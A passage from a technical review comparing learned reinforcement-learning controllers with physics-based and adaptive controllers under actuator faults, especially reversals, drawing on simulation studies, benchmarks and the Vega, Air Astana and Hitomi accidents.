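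They then trained new policies with randomized conditions and tested them on 100 combinations of mass, mass distribution and flap speed. A run counted as a success if the vehicle completed its trajectory without any angle leaving its safe range.

| Controller | Success rate | Median error in angle of attack | Error exceeded 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° |
| PID plus a learned correction (three training runs) | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° |
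| Pure RL (three training runs) | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° |

Pure RL succeeded most often and the fully analytic controller least often. PID was typically more precise than pure RL, but its worst errors were larger. The learned controllers used the flaps and thrusters more. The policies generalised well beyond their training range on one property, flap speed, which never fell below 25 radians per second in training but went down to 12 in the tests.

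Randomized training turned fragile end-to-end policies into ones more reliable than PID, without a separate fault estimator. This is strong evidence that the weakness in the first tests came largely from the training range. The finding does not extend to reversals. One policy can suit both slow and fast flaps because a slow flap, unlike a reversed one, still pushes in the right direction.

Tammam's docking study tested policies much further from their training conditions. The spacecraft is a simulated half-kilogram CubeSat, a satellite about 10 centimetres across. One network controls its movement and another its rotation. In the failure test, the satellite starts at rest at its goal. After 25 seconds, noise in the sensors and actuators starts to grow steadily, and both respond more slowly. The noise growth rate and the added delay vary between trials.

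Tammam compared three versions of the controller, with 100 trials each:

- The baseline, which trained on the full range of conditions from the start, ended about 400 metres from its goal on average and as much as 1,000 metres away in the worst trials.
- A version whose training conditions widened gradually stayed within 60 metres.
- A version that also had a safety filter, which adjusts commands to keep the satellite's speed and position within limits, stayed within 10 metres and averaged about 5.

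Tammam attributes the baseline's failure to a feedback loop. As noise and delay took the satellite into unfamiliar states, the policy issued near-maximum commands. These did not have their intended effect and took the satellite even further from the states the policy had trained on. This account is consistent with the physics, since a thruster force of 0.05 newtons accelerates half a kilogram at 0.1 metres per second squared, enough to cover 500 metres from rest in 100 seconds.

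The gradual version had no more memory than the baseline and ended its training with the same range of conditions, yet its errors were far smaller. How training introduces difficult conditions may therefore matter, as well as which conditions it includes. But the trials varied the faults without repeating the training, so chance differences in training could explain some of the gap. The test also combined sensor and actuator degradation, so it does not show how the baseline would handle an actuator fault with healthy sensors.

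### No memory of what the commands did

Standard RL algorithms assume that the policy's observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. A hidden actuator fault breaks this assumption, because the same angle, turning rate and command can lead to different motion depending on the fault.

The policies for the pendulum, the CubeSat and the satellite with two lost wheels all computed their commands from current measurements, so a reversed actuator would certainly have caused trouble. Swapping the motor leads in Xu and Tran's laboratory would have made even the successful policy drive the cart the wrong way and let the pendulum fall. A more accurate model of the healthy equipment would not have prevented this.

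The re-entry policy had slightly more information. Its inputs included the previous flap commands and the previous angles, so it was not memoryless and could in principle compare one command with the motion that followed. A useful estimate of an actuator's condition would usually need a longer record, because noise can hide the effect of a single command and a slow flap may take more than one control step to respond.

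If none of the possible faults reverses the actuator, a policy without memory can often be robust to them without identifying which one has occurred.

Memory is also useless without the right training. Suppose a policy for the earlier machine, in which next x = x + g·u, receives the last command and the change in x that followed. Without noise, dividing the change by the command gives g. If every training machine is healthy, g is always 1, so the rules u = −x and u = −x/g produce identical commands and earn identical rewards. Training therefore does not favor the second rule, which would also work on a reversed machine. A policy that learns u = −x will double the error at every step after a reversal, even though its inputs reveal the sign of g.

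Recovering from an unknown reversal therefore requires both memory and training on reversals. A policy trained on reversals but without memory can only average opposite commands.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The studies differ in which of these explanations they leave open.

| Policy | Worked before the change? | Did training cover the change? | Received past commands? | Result after the change |
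|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-entry, fixed training conditions (Fabisch and colleagues) | Yes | No | Only the previous flap commands | Worse than PID on attitude and mass distribution, better on slow flaps |
| Pendulum, simplified model (Xu and Tran) | Yes, in simulation | No | No | Failed 3 of 5 runs on real equipment |
| Docking baseline (Tammam) | Yes | No | No | Average error of about 400 metres |
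| Imitation of MPC (Lacedonio) | Not applicable: the wheels were already lost in training | Yes | No | Unsatisfactory control |
| End-to-end RL in AMPLE-GNC (Shojaei) | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | 0% |

Only the pendulum study changed the training model while keeping the rest of the learning set-up almost the same, so its results have the clearest explanation. For the docking policy, the effects of the lack of memory and the unfamiliar conditions are harder to separate. Information about how noisy its sensors had become might have helped the policy issue gentler commands, but Tammam did not test a version that had it.

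A few extra runs could separate the possible causes when an end-to-end policy fails under a fault. Testing the policy on the healthy machine shows whether training worked at all. If it did, the experimenter can retrain the same network with the fault included, using the same amount of training. If the retrained policy handles the fault, the original training range was too narrow.

If the retrained policy still fails, the next step is to train a version that receives the true actuator gain as an extra input. A real spacecraft would not have this number, but the run helps diagnose the failure. If performance improves a lot, the policy lacked information about the fault, and if it does not improve, the problem is the training or the network. Replacing the true gain with a record of recent commands and motion then shows how much of the improvement remains when the policy has to infer the fault.

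## Do controllers written from physics survive the same faults?

Operators have lost a rocket, an airliner and a space telescope because actuators pushed the wrong way, and none of the three had a learned controller.

### Accidents with reversed actuators

ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020) summarises an independent commission's findings on the European rocket Vega, which was carrying two satellites. The upper stage steers by pivoting its engine nozzle. During assembly, somebody misconnected the control lines of the actuators that move the nozzle, which inverted the steering commands. The first three stages flew normally. According to Main Engine Cut Off's *Vega Failure Traced to Inverted Cables* (2020), when the upper stage ignited about eight minutes after liftoff, the nozzle moved the wrong way in response to the guidance system's commands and the rocket tumbled.

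The commission blamed a misleading assembly procedure and found no flaw in the qualification of the design. It also found that later inspections and tests missed the inversion because the prescribed checks were inconsistent with some of the requirements. A ground test that commanded the nozzle to one side and recorded which way it moved would have caught the mistake.

On 11 November 2018, an Air Astana Embraer 190 took off from Alverca in Portugal after heavy maintenance, with six people on board. Mechanics had installed the aileron cables incorrectly, so the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, worked in reverse. The Portuguese investigators' final report, quoted at length in Aerossurance's *ERJ-190 Flying Control Rigging Error*, gives this error and inadequate inspection as the most probable cause of the accident. FlightGlobal describes a reconstruction from flight data in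 which the aircraft is rolled more than 90 degrees to the left while the yoke is turned hard to the right.

The crew debated ditching in the sea. AeroInside's *Astana E190 at Alverca on Nov 11th 2018, severe control problems* reports that they switched the flight controls to a direct mode, kept roll inputs to a minimum, and regained enough control to land after two unstable approaches. The aircraft was beyond economic repair. Small inputs are a sensible response to a reversed actuator if the machine is roughly stable by itself.

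Several checks could have prevented the flight. A warning message during maintenance led to 11 days of troubleshooting, with the manufacturer's support, but nobody found the reversed cables. The pilots then missed the reversal in the routine control check before takeoff. Investigators suggested that familiarity and expectation bias played a part, according to FlightGlobal's *Control-check 'routine' led E190 upset crew to miss reversed ailerons*. The manufacturer has since developed a software page for mechanics that compares the yoke's command with the ailerons' actual position.

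The third case is the X-ray observatory Hitomi, which broke up in March 2016. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, investigated the loss in its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016). According to Seradata, the trouble began when an inertial sensor measured a rotation of about 21.7 degrees per hour that did not exist, while the star tracker that usually overrides such errors was unavailable. The control system tried to cancel the false rotation and set the satellite turning.

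The reaction wheels then neared their limit, and the onboard computers switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to point the solar panels at the Sun. A bad setting made the thrusters spin the satellite faster, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*. Ground controllers had updated the thruster parameters on 28 February, after a deployment changed the satellite's mass distribution.

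Hitomi's thrusters were intact, but the controller used wrong numbers to convert a desired torque into firings, which had the same effect on the spin as a negative gain. The Register's *Jaxa's litany of errors spun Hitomi to pieces* (2016) reports that the agency's analysis centred on missing protocols for managing the thruster change and on disabled safety systems. Firing the thrusters once, briefly, after the update and comparing the predicted and measured change in rotation would probably have exposed the bad setting. A constant sensor error like the one that started the spin would not have hidden it, because such an error cancels when the rotation measured before the firing is subtracted from the rotation measured after.

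In all three cases, people could have found the fault by sending one command and watching what moved. A controller can also compare its commands with the resulting motion during operation, but for some faults it doesn't need to.

### What a single fixed law can cover

Masti and colleagues apply passive fault tolerance, a single fixed law for a whole set of faults, to underwater vehicles. They compute the law by alternating between two programs. The "learner" computes a law u = K·x, with commands capped at the thrusters' limits, and an energy-like quantity V(x) = xᵀPx. The "verifier" then searches the permitted faults and operating states for a case in which V fails to shrink as required. If it finds one, the learner adds the case to its list and computes a new K and V. If there is none, the vehicle settles under every permitted fault, provided it starts within a certain region. Although one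 program is called a learner, the resulting controller contains no neural network, only a matrix of constants.

Only one thruster may be faulty at a time, with an effectiveness between 0 and 1. Masti and colleagues justify the one-fault limit with a survey of 205 underwater missions totalling over 5,000 days. Actuator faults ended 11 of the missions, and each of those 11 had only one such fault.

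For a simulated vehicle with three thrusters, the two programs found a control law in seven rounds and less than three seconds. When first one thruster and then another was cut to 10% of its strength, the vehicle tracked its target speed about as well as it did under an aggressive version of a standard robust controller, and the guaranteed region was larger. In a tougher test, a four-thruster vehicle travelled around the underwater foundation of a wind turbine for 38 minutes while each thruster in turn failed completely for 60 seconds. The vehicle finished its route. Its worst error, 36% in sideways speed, came just after a failure that coincided with a change of course.

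The fixed law tolerates faults but can be slower. In a test that started from rest, it took 60 seconds to reach a new heading, while a model predictive controller (MPC) that assumed healthy thrusters took 10. The MPC did much worse when the vehicle started far from its target, and it needed about 155 times as much memory.

With a single actuator, the permitted range of g can run from −1 to 1 only if the machine is stable without control. For a given state and command, the next state moves along a straight line as g changes, and V is convex, so V at g = 0 is at most the average of its values at g = 1 and g = −1. If V shrinks at both ends of the range, it also shrinks at g = 0, where the actuator is dead, so the machine must settle without control.

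Spare actuators make it more likely that a control law can tolerate a reversed thruster. By the same argument, a law that tolerates the reversal of one thruster must also tolerate its complete loss. The law for the four-thruster vehicle already tolerates such a loss, but that doesn't guarantee it would tolerate a reversal. Masti and colleagues did not test a reversal, though their verifier could in principle search for one.

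### Why adaptive control usually needs the sign

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while the machine runs. Designing the standard kind requires knowing the sign of the gain but not its size, as a short derivation shows.

Let the error follow x′ = a·x + g·u, where x′ is the rate of change of x, and let the controller apply u = −k·x with an adjustable k. Some ideal value k* = (a + 1)/g would give x′ = −x, a steady decay. The designer knows neither a nor g, and so cannot compute k*. The usual method is to define a quantity that combines the error with the distance from the ideal setting:

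V = x²/2 + |g|·(k − k*)²/2

Its rate of change is

V′ = −x² − g·(k − k*)·x² + |g|·(k − k*)·k′

The middle term is a problem because it can have either sign, but the designer chooses k′, the rule for adjusting k. Setting k′ = sign(g)·x² makes the last two terms cancel and leaves V′ = −x², so V falls as long as any error remains. The rule does not contain a, k* or the size of g, but it needs the sign of g for the terms to cancel.

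Adaptation with the wrong sign is worse than no adaptation. Suppose a = 0, the error starts at 1, k starts at 0, and the designer assumes a positive gain when g is −1. The equations become x′ = k·x and k′ = x², with the exact solution k = tan t and x = 1/cos t. Both reach infinity after π/2 (about 1.6) seconds. With a fixed k on the same reversed actuator, the error would grow exponentially but stay finite at any finite time. On a real machine, the actuator would hit its limit first and stay there, pushing the wrong way.

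### Adaptive control of a simulated airliner and a real F-15

Flight experiments with adaptive control have covered severe faults, but mostly ones that don't reverse the direction of a control's effect. *Retrospective Cost Adaptive Control of the Generic Transport Model Under Abrupt Faults* (Ansari and Bernstein, 2018) used NASA's detailed simulation of a scaled transport aircraft. Every tenth of a second, the method computes which controller coefficients would have given better results over the flight so far and uses them for the next command, without trying to identify the fault.

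All the coefficients started at zero, and all nine scenarios used the same tuning. The scenarios included sudden shifts in the centre of gravity, a 30% cut in one aerodynamic force coefficient together with a 40% increase in another, a jammed rudder and a failed engine. The controller recovered in every scenario. When the right engine failed, the controller raised the left throttle from about 20% to 34% and deflected the ailerons and rudder against the uneven thrust. The airspeed error peaked at 10.9 knots and was 0.1 knots 200 seconds after the failure.

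The method needs a model of what the actuators do to compute how different commands would have changed past errors. Ansari and Bernstein's model contained only a four-step delay for each channel, with a plus sign for the throttle and rudder and a minus sign for the elevator and ailerons. They chose these entries from the response of the healthy aircraft. None of the nine scenarios reversed a control surface. A reversal would have made the sign in the model wrong, and the optimiser should then have moved the coefficients in the wrong direction, as in the derivation above. The controller also received the actual positions of the surfaces, so it had more information about a jam than a controller that receives only measurements of the aircraft's motion.

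In *Minimal Modeling Adaptive Control of the NASA Generic Transport Model*, an earlier study on the same simulation, Yu, Rahman and colleagues looked for the faults that make the method fail. They commanded a 90-degree change of heading at the moment of the fault. One controller that commanded all the surfaces together coped with every tested limit on how far the rudder or ailerons could move, and with every tested deadzone (a range of small commands that have no effect). It failed under only the most severe limit on rudder speed. It handled jams less well, tolerating ailerons stuck within 2 degrees of their normal position but not a rudder stuck even 1 degree from its normal position.

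The result depended heavily on the information the controller had about the actuators' effect. In a simpler task, keeping the wings level, Yu and colleagues tried giving the controller the effect of a command on the healthy aircraft after one, two, three, four or five steps. With the three-step effect and the tuning that worked best for it, the controller coped with every rudder jam of up to 6 degrees and every aileron jam of up to 3 degrees, in either direction. With the one-step effect, it failed at every aileron jam angle, including zero, even though that value, like the other four, was correct for the healthy aircraft. Yu and colleagues did not test a reversed surface either.

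NASA has also tested an adaptive controller in flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (2007) describes a modified F-15 in which a neural network adjusted its weights in flight and added corrections to a model-based controller. The test system simulated a failure by freezing one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that normally move together to pitch the aircraft. With one frozen, a pitch command also causes a roll. Pilots flew in formation with the network on and off. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch but also brought a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response amplify each other.

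A follow-up paper, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, 2009), similarly reports that in the first flights the network helped when simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but helped little or not at all with failed control surfaces. A redesigned adaptive controller handled surface failures significantly better than both the original network and the controller without adaptation.

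The stabilator flights froze a control surface, so they tested a stuck actuator rather than a reversed one. They show that adding a network to a sound physical controller can solve one problem but introduce another, and that a better adaptation rule can remove much of the new problem.

### Nussbaum's law tries both directions

In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed, in *Some Remarks on a Conjecture in Parameter Adaptive Control*, that an adaptive controller can work without knowing the sign. A common version of the law is

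u = N(k)·x, k′ = x², N(k) = k² cos k

k grows as long as there is any error. As it grows, cos k alternates between positive and negative, so the controller pushes one way, then the other, harder each time. Eventually it pushes hard enough in the right direction, the error vanishes, and k stops growing.

The proof is short. For the machine x′ = a·x + g·u with k starting at 0, the equations integrate to

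x² = x₀² + 2a·k + 2g·(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

where x₀ is the initial error. If k kept growing, the last term would swing between about +2|g|k² and −2|g|k², whatever the sign of g, while the term 2a·k would grow only in proportion to k. Sooner or later the right-hand side would be negative. A square cannot be negative, so k has to stop somewhere, and because k grows at the rate x², the error must die out.

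The same formula gives the size of the transient. Take a = 1 and an initial error of 1.

- With g = 1, the law first pushes the wrong way. The error peaks at 2.3, and k settles at about 2.8.
- With g = −1, the law first pushes the right way, but too weakly to overcome the machine's own growth. It then reverses, makes the error worse, and reverses again. The error peaks at 7.1, and the largest command is about 140.

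Starting closer to the target barely lowers the peak. With g = −1 and an initial error of 0.1, the peak is still 7.1. This is because k has to pass through the same range of wrong values before it reaches the right one, and only a large error can move it through that range.

Reversals during operation are even worse. Suppose k has settled at 2.8 on a healthy actuator, and the actuator then reverses. Any tiny disturbance grows to 6.1 before the law recovers. If the actuator later returns to normal, the next peak is about 11, because k never decreases and each new search starts with a stronger push than the last.

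Few real actuators could deliver this. If the actuator were limited to a force of 5, this machine could not recover from an error of 7.1 even with the right sign, and the proof, which assumes unlimited commands, would no longer apply. Nussbaum's law shows that, in principle, a controller does not need to know the sign in advance. But it is a poor practical remedy for a reversed thruster, because it uses the error only to decide how long to keep searching and never compares a command with its effect.

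### Estimating the gain while the machine runs

Making that comparison takes only a little arithmetic. Let c be the change in the command from one step to the next, and m the change in acceleration that follows. With an inertia of 1, m = g·c plus noise. The least-squares estimate of g, the value that minimises the total squared mismatch, is

ĝ = (sum of c·m) / (sum of c²)

The denominator is always positive, so the estimate has the same sign as the numerator. ĝ is positive if commands and accelerations mostly change in the same direction and negative if they mostly change in opposite directions. Working with changes also removes a constant bias, because the bias is the same before and after. A recursive version updates the estimate at each step without storing past data, and usually gives old measurements less weight. For several actuators, ĝ is a matrix whose entries give the effect of each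 actuator on each axis.

Incremental control uses this estimate directly. Instead of computing the whole command from a model of the machine, it measures the present acceleration and corrects the previous command:

new command = old command + (desired acceleration − measured acceleration) / ĝ

The method needs no model of drag, load or steady disturbances, because the measured acceleration already includes them. If the machine responds within one step, each update multiplies the acceleration error by 1 − g/ĝ, where g is the true gain and ĝ is its estimate, so the error shrinks only if g/ĝ is between 0 and 2. An estimate that is too large slows the correction down, and an estimate of less than half the true gain makes the loop unstable. An estimate with the wrong sign always makes it unstable. For example, with ĝ = 1 and g = −1, the error doubles at every step.

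If the controller also updates ĝ, it can recover from a wrong sign, but not smoothly. Suppose g is −1, ĝ starts at 1, and the controller gives this starting value as much weight as ten past commands of size 1. The desired acceleration differs from the measured one by 1.

| Step | Estimate used | Change in command | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
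| 3 | 0.18 | 25 | 29 |
| 4 | −0.97 | −30 | −0.9 |
| 5 | −0.99 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The data move the estimate from 1 towards −1, bringing it close to zero on the way. Because the controller divides by the estimate, it issues its largest wrong command just before the estimate changes to the correct sign. That command also produces the data that correct the sign.

A designer might forbid estimates below 0.1 to avoid dividing by a number near zero, but this can make things worse. The estimate could then never become negative, and once it reached 0.1, the error would grow elevenfold at every step. It is safer to limit how much the command can change in one step, or to keep the estimate out of the control law until there is enough data to trust its sign. Giving the starting value less weight also helps. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 10, the error in this example never exceeds 4.

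### A quadrotor that identifies itself in mid-air

In *Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (2024), Blaha, Smeur and Remes of Delft University of Technology took this to its limit by flying a small four-rotor drone with software that started with none of the drone's control parameters. After somebody throws the drone into the air, the software spends 450 milliseconds running the motors through a sequence of strong commands and recording the rotor speeds and the resulting motion. It does not try to stabilise the drone during this time, but it limits the commands so that the drone does not spin faster than its gyroscope can measure.

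Recursive least squares estimates 52 parameters from these records, including each rotor's effect on the drone's motion. An incremental controller then uses them to stop the tumbling and turn the drone upright, and another control law flies it to a chosen position. The drone recovered in all 57 live experiments, from throws as low as 3.5 metres, a height from which a fall takes about 0.85 seconds. In simulated throws of randomly generated quadrotors, the estimated parameters were typically within 10% of their true values.

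A rotor on one side of the drone rolls it one way, and a rotor on the other side rolls it the opposite way. A controller that starts without these parameters has to learn their signs as well as their sizes from data. The throw is therefore a stronger test of sign identification than any of the flights with jammed surfaces, even though nothing on the drone was faulty. It is easier than a fault in flight in one respect, because the software starts with no estimates and begins testing at once. After a reversal mid-flight, a controller has a confident estimate that has just become wrong, and it may not have half a second of free fall in which to replace it.

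Like the PD formula, the drone's incremental law is derived from physics and would fail if its signs were wrong. A physical model therefore does not by itself protect against reversal. Estimating the gain from commands and their effects does, if the estimate can change sign and the machine can survive the test. This distinction also matters when interpreting the 55% that the strongest classical adaptive controller scored in Shojaei's spacecraft comparison, because adaptive controllers that assume the sign and those that estimate it are very different baselines for a learned controller.

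## Can a learned policy recover if it is trained to infer the fault?

The thrown quadrotor used a formula, least squares, to estimate each rotor's effect. A neural network can learn from examples to make the same kind of estimate, which a learned policy then takes as input. Policies trained this way have recovered from reversed actuators in simulation, but only when their training included reversals.

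### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) so that a four-legged robot, the 12-kilogram A1, could walk over ground it had never trained on. A simulator contains exact values for conditions that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as the friction under its feet. RMA uses these values during training and later replaces them with an estimate:

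1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers: the size and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the terrain. An encoder network compresses them into a code of eight numbers. The base policy receives this code, the robot's present state and its own previous command. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, so the code comes to contain whatever helps the policy earn reward.
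2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to produce the same code without the 17 numbers. Its input is the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. Training minimises the mean squared difference between its code and the encoder's.
3. On the real robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. It updates the code ten times a second, while the base policy issues 100 commands a second.

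The second step works because the actual movement differs from the commanded movement in a way that depends on the hidden conditions. As with the satellite controller trained by imitation, the module's own errors can lead to states missing from its training data. To cover such states, Kumar and colleagues ran the policy on the module's estimates, which were poor at first, and paired the resulting motion with the correct code.

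In simulated tests that changed the hidden conditions about once a second, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with domain randomization alone and 76.2% for one that always received the correct code. Using half a second of history, RMA therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the other two policies. A real A1 robot with plastic-wrapped feet crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. In the run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, two of the code's eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip.

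Two simpler designs did worse. In one, a network estimated the 17 physical values instead of the code, and its success rate was only 56.5%. Different conditions can produce the same motion, so the individual values are hard to recover, and the policy doesn't need them. In the other, a single policy received the whole history, with no separate module. It walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

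The motor faults in this study were mild. Motor strength ranged from 0.90 to 1.10 in training and from 0.88 to 1.22 in the tests, and no motor ran backwards. The base policy also outputs target joint angles, which a fixed PD formula turns into torques. With a reversed motor, that formula would push the joint away from its target, and 100 times a second the policy would have to choose target angles that counteracted the formula. RMA can still handle reversals in other machines, as Shojaei's spacecraft controller did.

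### RMA training does not reward test commands

In the one-step machine from earlier, next x = x + g·u, where g is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the code z is g itself. With the correct code, the base policy u = −z·x removes the error in one step. It does not need a test command, because its input already contains the sign of g.

The adaptation module receives only the history, so the estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the average of z over the training cases that fit that history. Before the first command, this average is 0. The base policy then commands zero, like the averaged policy from earlier, and never generates the data that would reveal the sign. The second training step does not reward a test push.

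Most real machines would avoid this problem. A walking robot moves its joints constantly, and a trained policy does not have to output exactly zero when z is 0. A reversal in the middle of a manoeuvre is also easy to detect, because the estimate is still near 1 and the policy is issuing large commands. The risk is greatest when a machine has rested on its target for longer than the history window, because the window then contains almost no information about the actuator and the module's estimate has returned to the average of its training cases.

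### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark from changes that make an averaged policy fail, and they report scores on 14 simulated tasks. Five multiply every command by 1 or −1, three swap two actuators, and one varies coefficients that determine which way a command pushes, among other things. The other five vary only properties such as gravity, friction and actuator strength, and a single policy can do well across their whole range.

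The tasks with reversals also varied a second property. When balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the pole's length ranged from 0.3 to 0.85 in training, and the hardest tests used shorter and longer poles, from 0.1 to 2.0. Each method trained on 20 combinations of conditions per task and was then tested on 20 new combinations inside the training range and 20 outside it, with ten runs of each. Benad and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

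Their own method, DMA*-SH, infers the condition by learning to predict motion:

- An encoder reads a random fifth of the last 24 or 128 steps, depending on the task. Each step consists of a state, a command and the change in state that followed. The encoder outputs a code of eight numbers.
- A hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network, turns the code into weights for a small "adapter".
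- The same adapter weights go into three networks: a predictor of the next change in state, the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward during training.
- Only the prediction error trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. The reward trains the rest of the policy and the critic.

Unlike RMA, this method doesn't need the true fault values even in training, because it can check its predictions against the actual motion. Prediction also gives feedback at every step. If the code contains the wrong sign, the predicted motion is immediately wrong, whereas a policy that is still pushing the wrong way earns little reward to learn from. When Benad and colleagues also trained the hypernetwork on the policy's reward, returns fell almost to zero on the reversal-type tasks they tested.

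Outside the training range, DMA*-SH scored an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for domain randomization and 0.61 for a standard policy that received the true conditions as extra inputs. The relative gains were 58.1% and 11.5%, respectively.

| Method | Information about the condition | Score, non-overlapping tasks | Score, overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 0.37 | 0.55 |
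| Concat | True values, appended to the input | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Decision Adapter | True values, used to generate weights | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Amago | The policy's own memory | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| DMA* | Inferred code, appended to the input | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| DMA*-SH | Inferred code, used to generate weights | 0.73 | 0.59 |

DMA*-SH scored nearly twice as high as domain randomization on the nine non-overlapping tasks, where different conditions need incompatible commands, but only 7% higher on the five overlapping tasks. The earlier averaging calculation predicts this pattern.

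The training curves also suggest that the sign is the decisive information. In a task where a force moves a point mass to a goal, returns jumped to their maximum at about the time the code began to identify the sign reliably. The code later gained information about the mass, but returns did not rise further.

### Multiplying by the sign or appending it

The simpler of two ways to give a policy an inferred sign is to append it to the policy's other inputs. DMA*-SH instead uses the sign to change the policy's weights.

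For a reversal, the ideal command is the normal command multiplied by the sign c. Benad and colleagues prove that a standard network cannot compute such a product, c·x, exactly if c and x both vary continuously and arrive as ordinary inputs. Standard layers of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) produce a function made of linear pieces. Within each piece, x has the same effect on the output for every value of c, whereas in the product that effect changes with c everywhere. A network can compute the product directly if it uses c to generate a weight that multiplies x.

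The proof says less about a perfectly known sign. If c is exactly 1 or −1 and x lies between −1 and 1, the rule

u = 1 − |x + c|

equals −c·x, and a network can build it from two ReLU units. The trouble starts when the estimate of c is uncertain. Suppose the actuator is healthy, the error x is 0.2, and the estimate of c is 0.5. Multiplication gives a command of −0.1, which is weak but in the right direction. The rule above gives +0.3, which pushes the wrong way. At x = 0, where no command is needed, it gives +0.5. A trained network could draw its pieces elsewhere, but it has to change abruptly from one command to its opposite somewhere between c = −1 and c = 1, and an error in the estimate can put it on the wrong side.

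Two pairs of methods in the table differ mainly in whether they generate weights or append inputs. Generating weights raised the score on non-overlapping tasks by 0.05 in both the pair given the true values (Concat and Decision Adapter) and the pair using an inferred code (DMA* and DMA*-SH). On overlapping tasks the gains were 0.02 and 0.01. Both policies in the first pair received exact values, so sensitivity to a noisy estimate can't explain the difference between them. Benad and colleagues suggest that appending the values encourages a policy to depend on fine details of the training conditions, such as the exact mass, which then mislead it outside the training range.

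Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared the same two options on a simulated small aircraft with a stuck rudder or aileron. Their controllers received six numbers giving the stuck surface and its angle, which position sensors on the surfaces might provide, so they didn't have to infer the fault. One policy took these numbers as extra inputs. In two others, a hypernetwork used them to adjust the policy, either by scaling and shifting the output of each hidden unit (FiLM) or by adding a correction to the weight matrices (LoRA).

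All three policies trained on surfaces stuck at a fixed angle, at up to half of the maximum deflection. The tests added "flutter", which training had not included: for between 1 and 10 seconds, the faulty surface jumped from one angle to another every 0.2 to 1 second, regardless of the command. The largest distance from the planned path in 1,000 test flights per set was:

| Policy | Stuck rudder | Fluttering rudder |
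|---|---|---|
| Fault appended to the input | 37 m | 160 m |
| FiLM | 21 m | 27 m |
| LoRA | 22 m | 30 m |

The gap under flutter is large, but chance differences in training may explain some of it. Marquis and Farhood report the best policy of each type, and the two adjustable policies also had more than twice as many total parameters. One LoRA variant with an intermediate-sized correction was unstable and had peak errors above 150 metres under flutter. FiLM lost much of its advantage when the critic received the fault as an ordinary input. Changing a policy's weights can help it use fault information, but these results don't show that it helps reliably.

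None of the flights had a reversed surface, which, unlike a stuck one, would still work if the controller flipped its command.

### An end-to-end policy with a long memory

The strongest evidence that end-to-end control is not inherently fragile comes from Amago, a baseline in Benad and colleagues' own tests. Amago is a general-purpose reinforcement learning method whose policy has a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step. The policy receives no fault estimate and has no separately trained module to infer one. It learns both how to update its memory and which commands to send from reward alone.

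On the non-overlapping tasks outside the training range, Amago scored 0.63, compared with 0.64 for the policy that received the true conditions as inputs and 0.37 for domain randomization. In the point-mass task with reversals, Amago scored 52 out of 100, domain randomization 16 and DMA*-SH 71. Amago's network was considerably larger than the others, so memory is not the only difference. But according to the proof about memoryless policies, no policy without memory can perform well on average on these tasks, however large its network is.

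Training on reward also favors testing the actuator if the policy has memory. Suppose the one-step example starts at x = 1 and the sign is hidden from the policy. A command of zero leaves a squared error of 1 at every step. A test push of 0.1 makes the next error either 0.9 or 1.1, for an average squared error of 1.01, but the policy can then use the result to remove the error completely. Over two or more steps, testing therefore gives a lower total squared error on average. Reinforcement learning can discover this strategy, while RMA's second training step cannot reward it.

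Memory does not always produce this result. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) trained four recurrent policies on reward alone to control a simulated floating platform with faulty thrusters. When four thrusters were faulty at once, the best of them reached its target in 4.0% of runs.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Amago was designed to learn from long histories, while the platform's policies used a standard algorithm with a fairly small memory. Their inputs also left out the commands. A recurrent network can partly reconstruct its own commands from its earlier computations, but during training the algorithm adds random variation that does not appear in the inputs. The policies therefore had to estimate the thrusters' response without an exact record of their commands.

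### Showing the faults only to the critic

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez found a much better way to train end-to-end policies for the same platform. The platform has eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, and it has to move to a point up to 3 metres away and stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 steps. A faulty thruster may be weak, dead or jammed partly open. They model the output of each thruster as s·u + δ, where s and δ both lie between 0 and 1.

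Castan and Olivarez-Mendez changed only the critic. During training, the algorithm strengthens a command if the reward that followed was higher than the critic predicted, and weakens it if the reward was lower. An ordinary critic predicts the same reward whether all the thrusters work or four have failed, so the algorithm weakens good commands on a badly damaged platform because their reward is lower than predicted. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez gave the critic the true values of s and δ, so that it compared each run with what was achievable under the same faults. The policy never received these values, and the critic is not used after training.

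With four faulty thrusters, the success rates were:

| Policy | Trained with faults? | Critic saw the faults? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | No | 4.8% |
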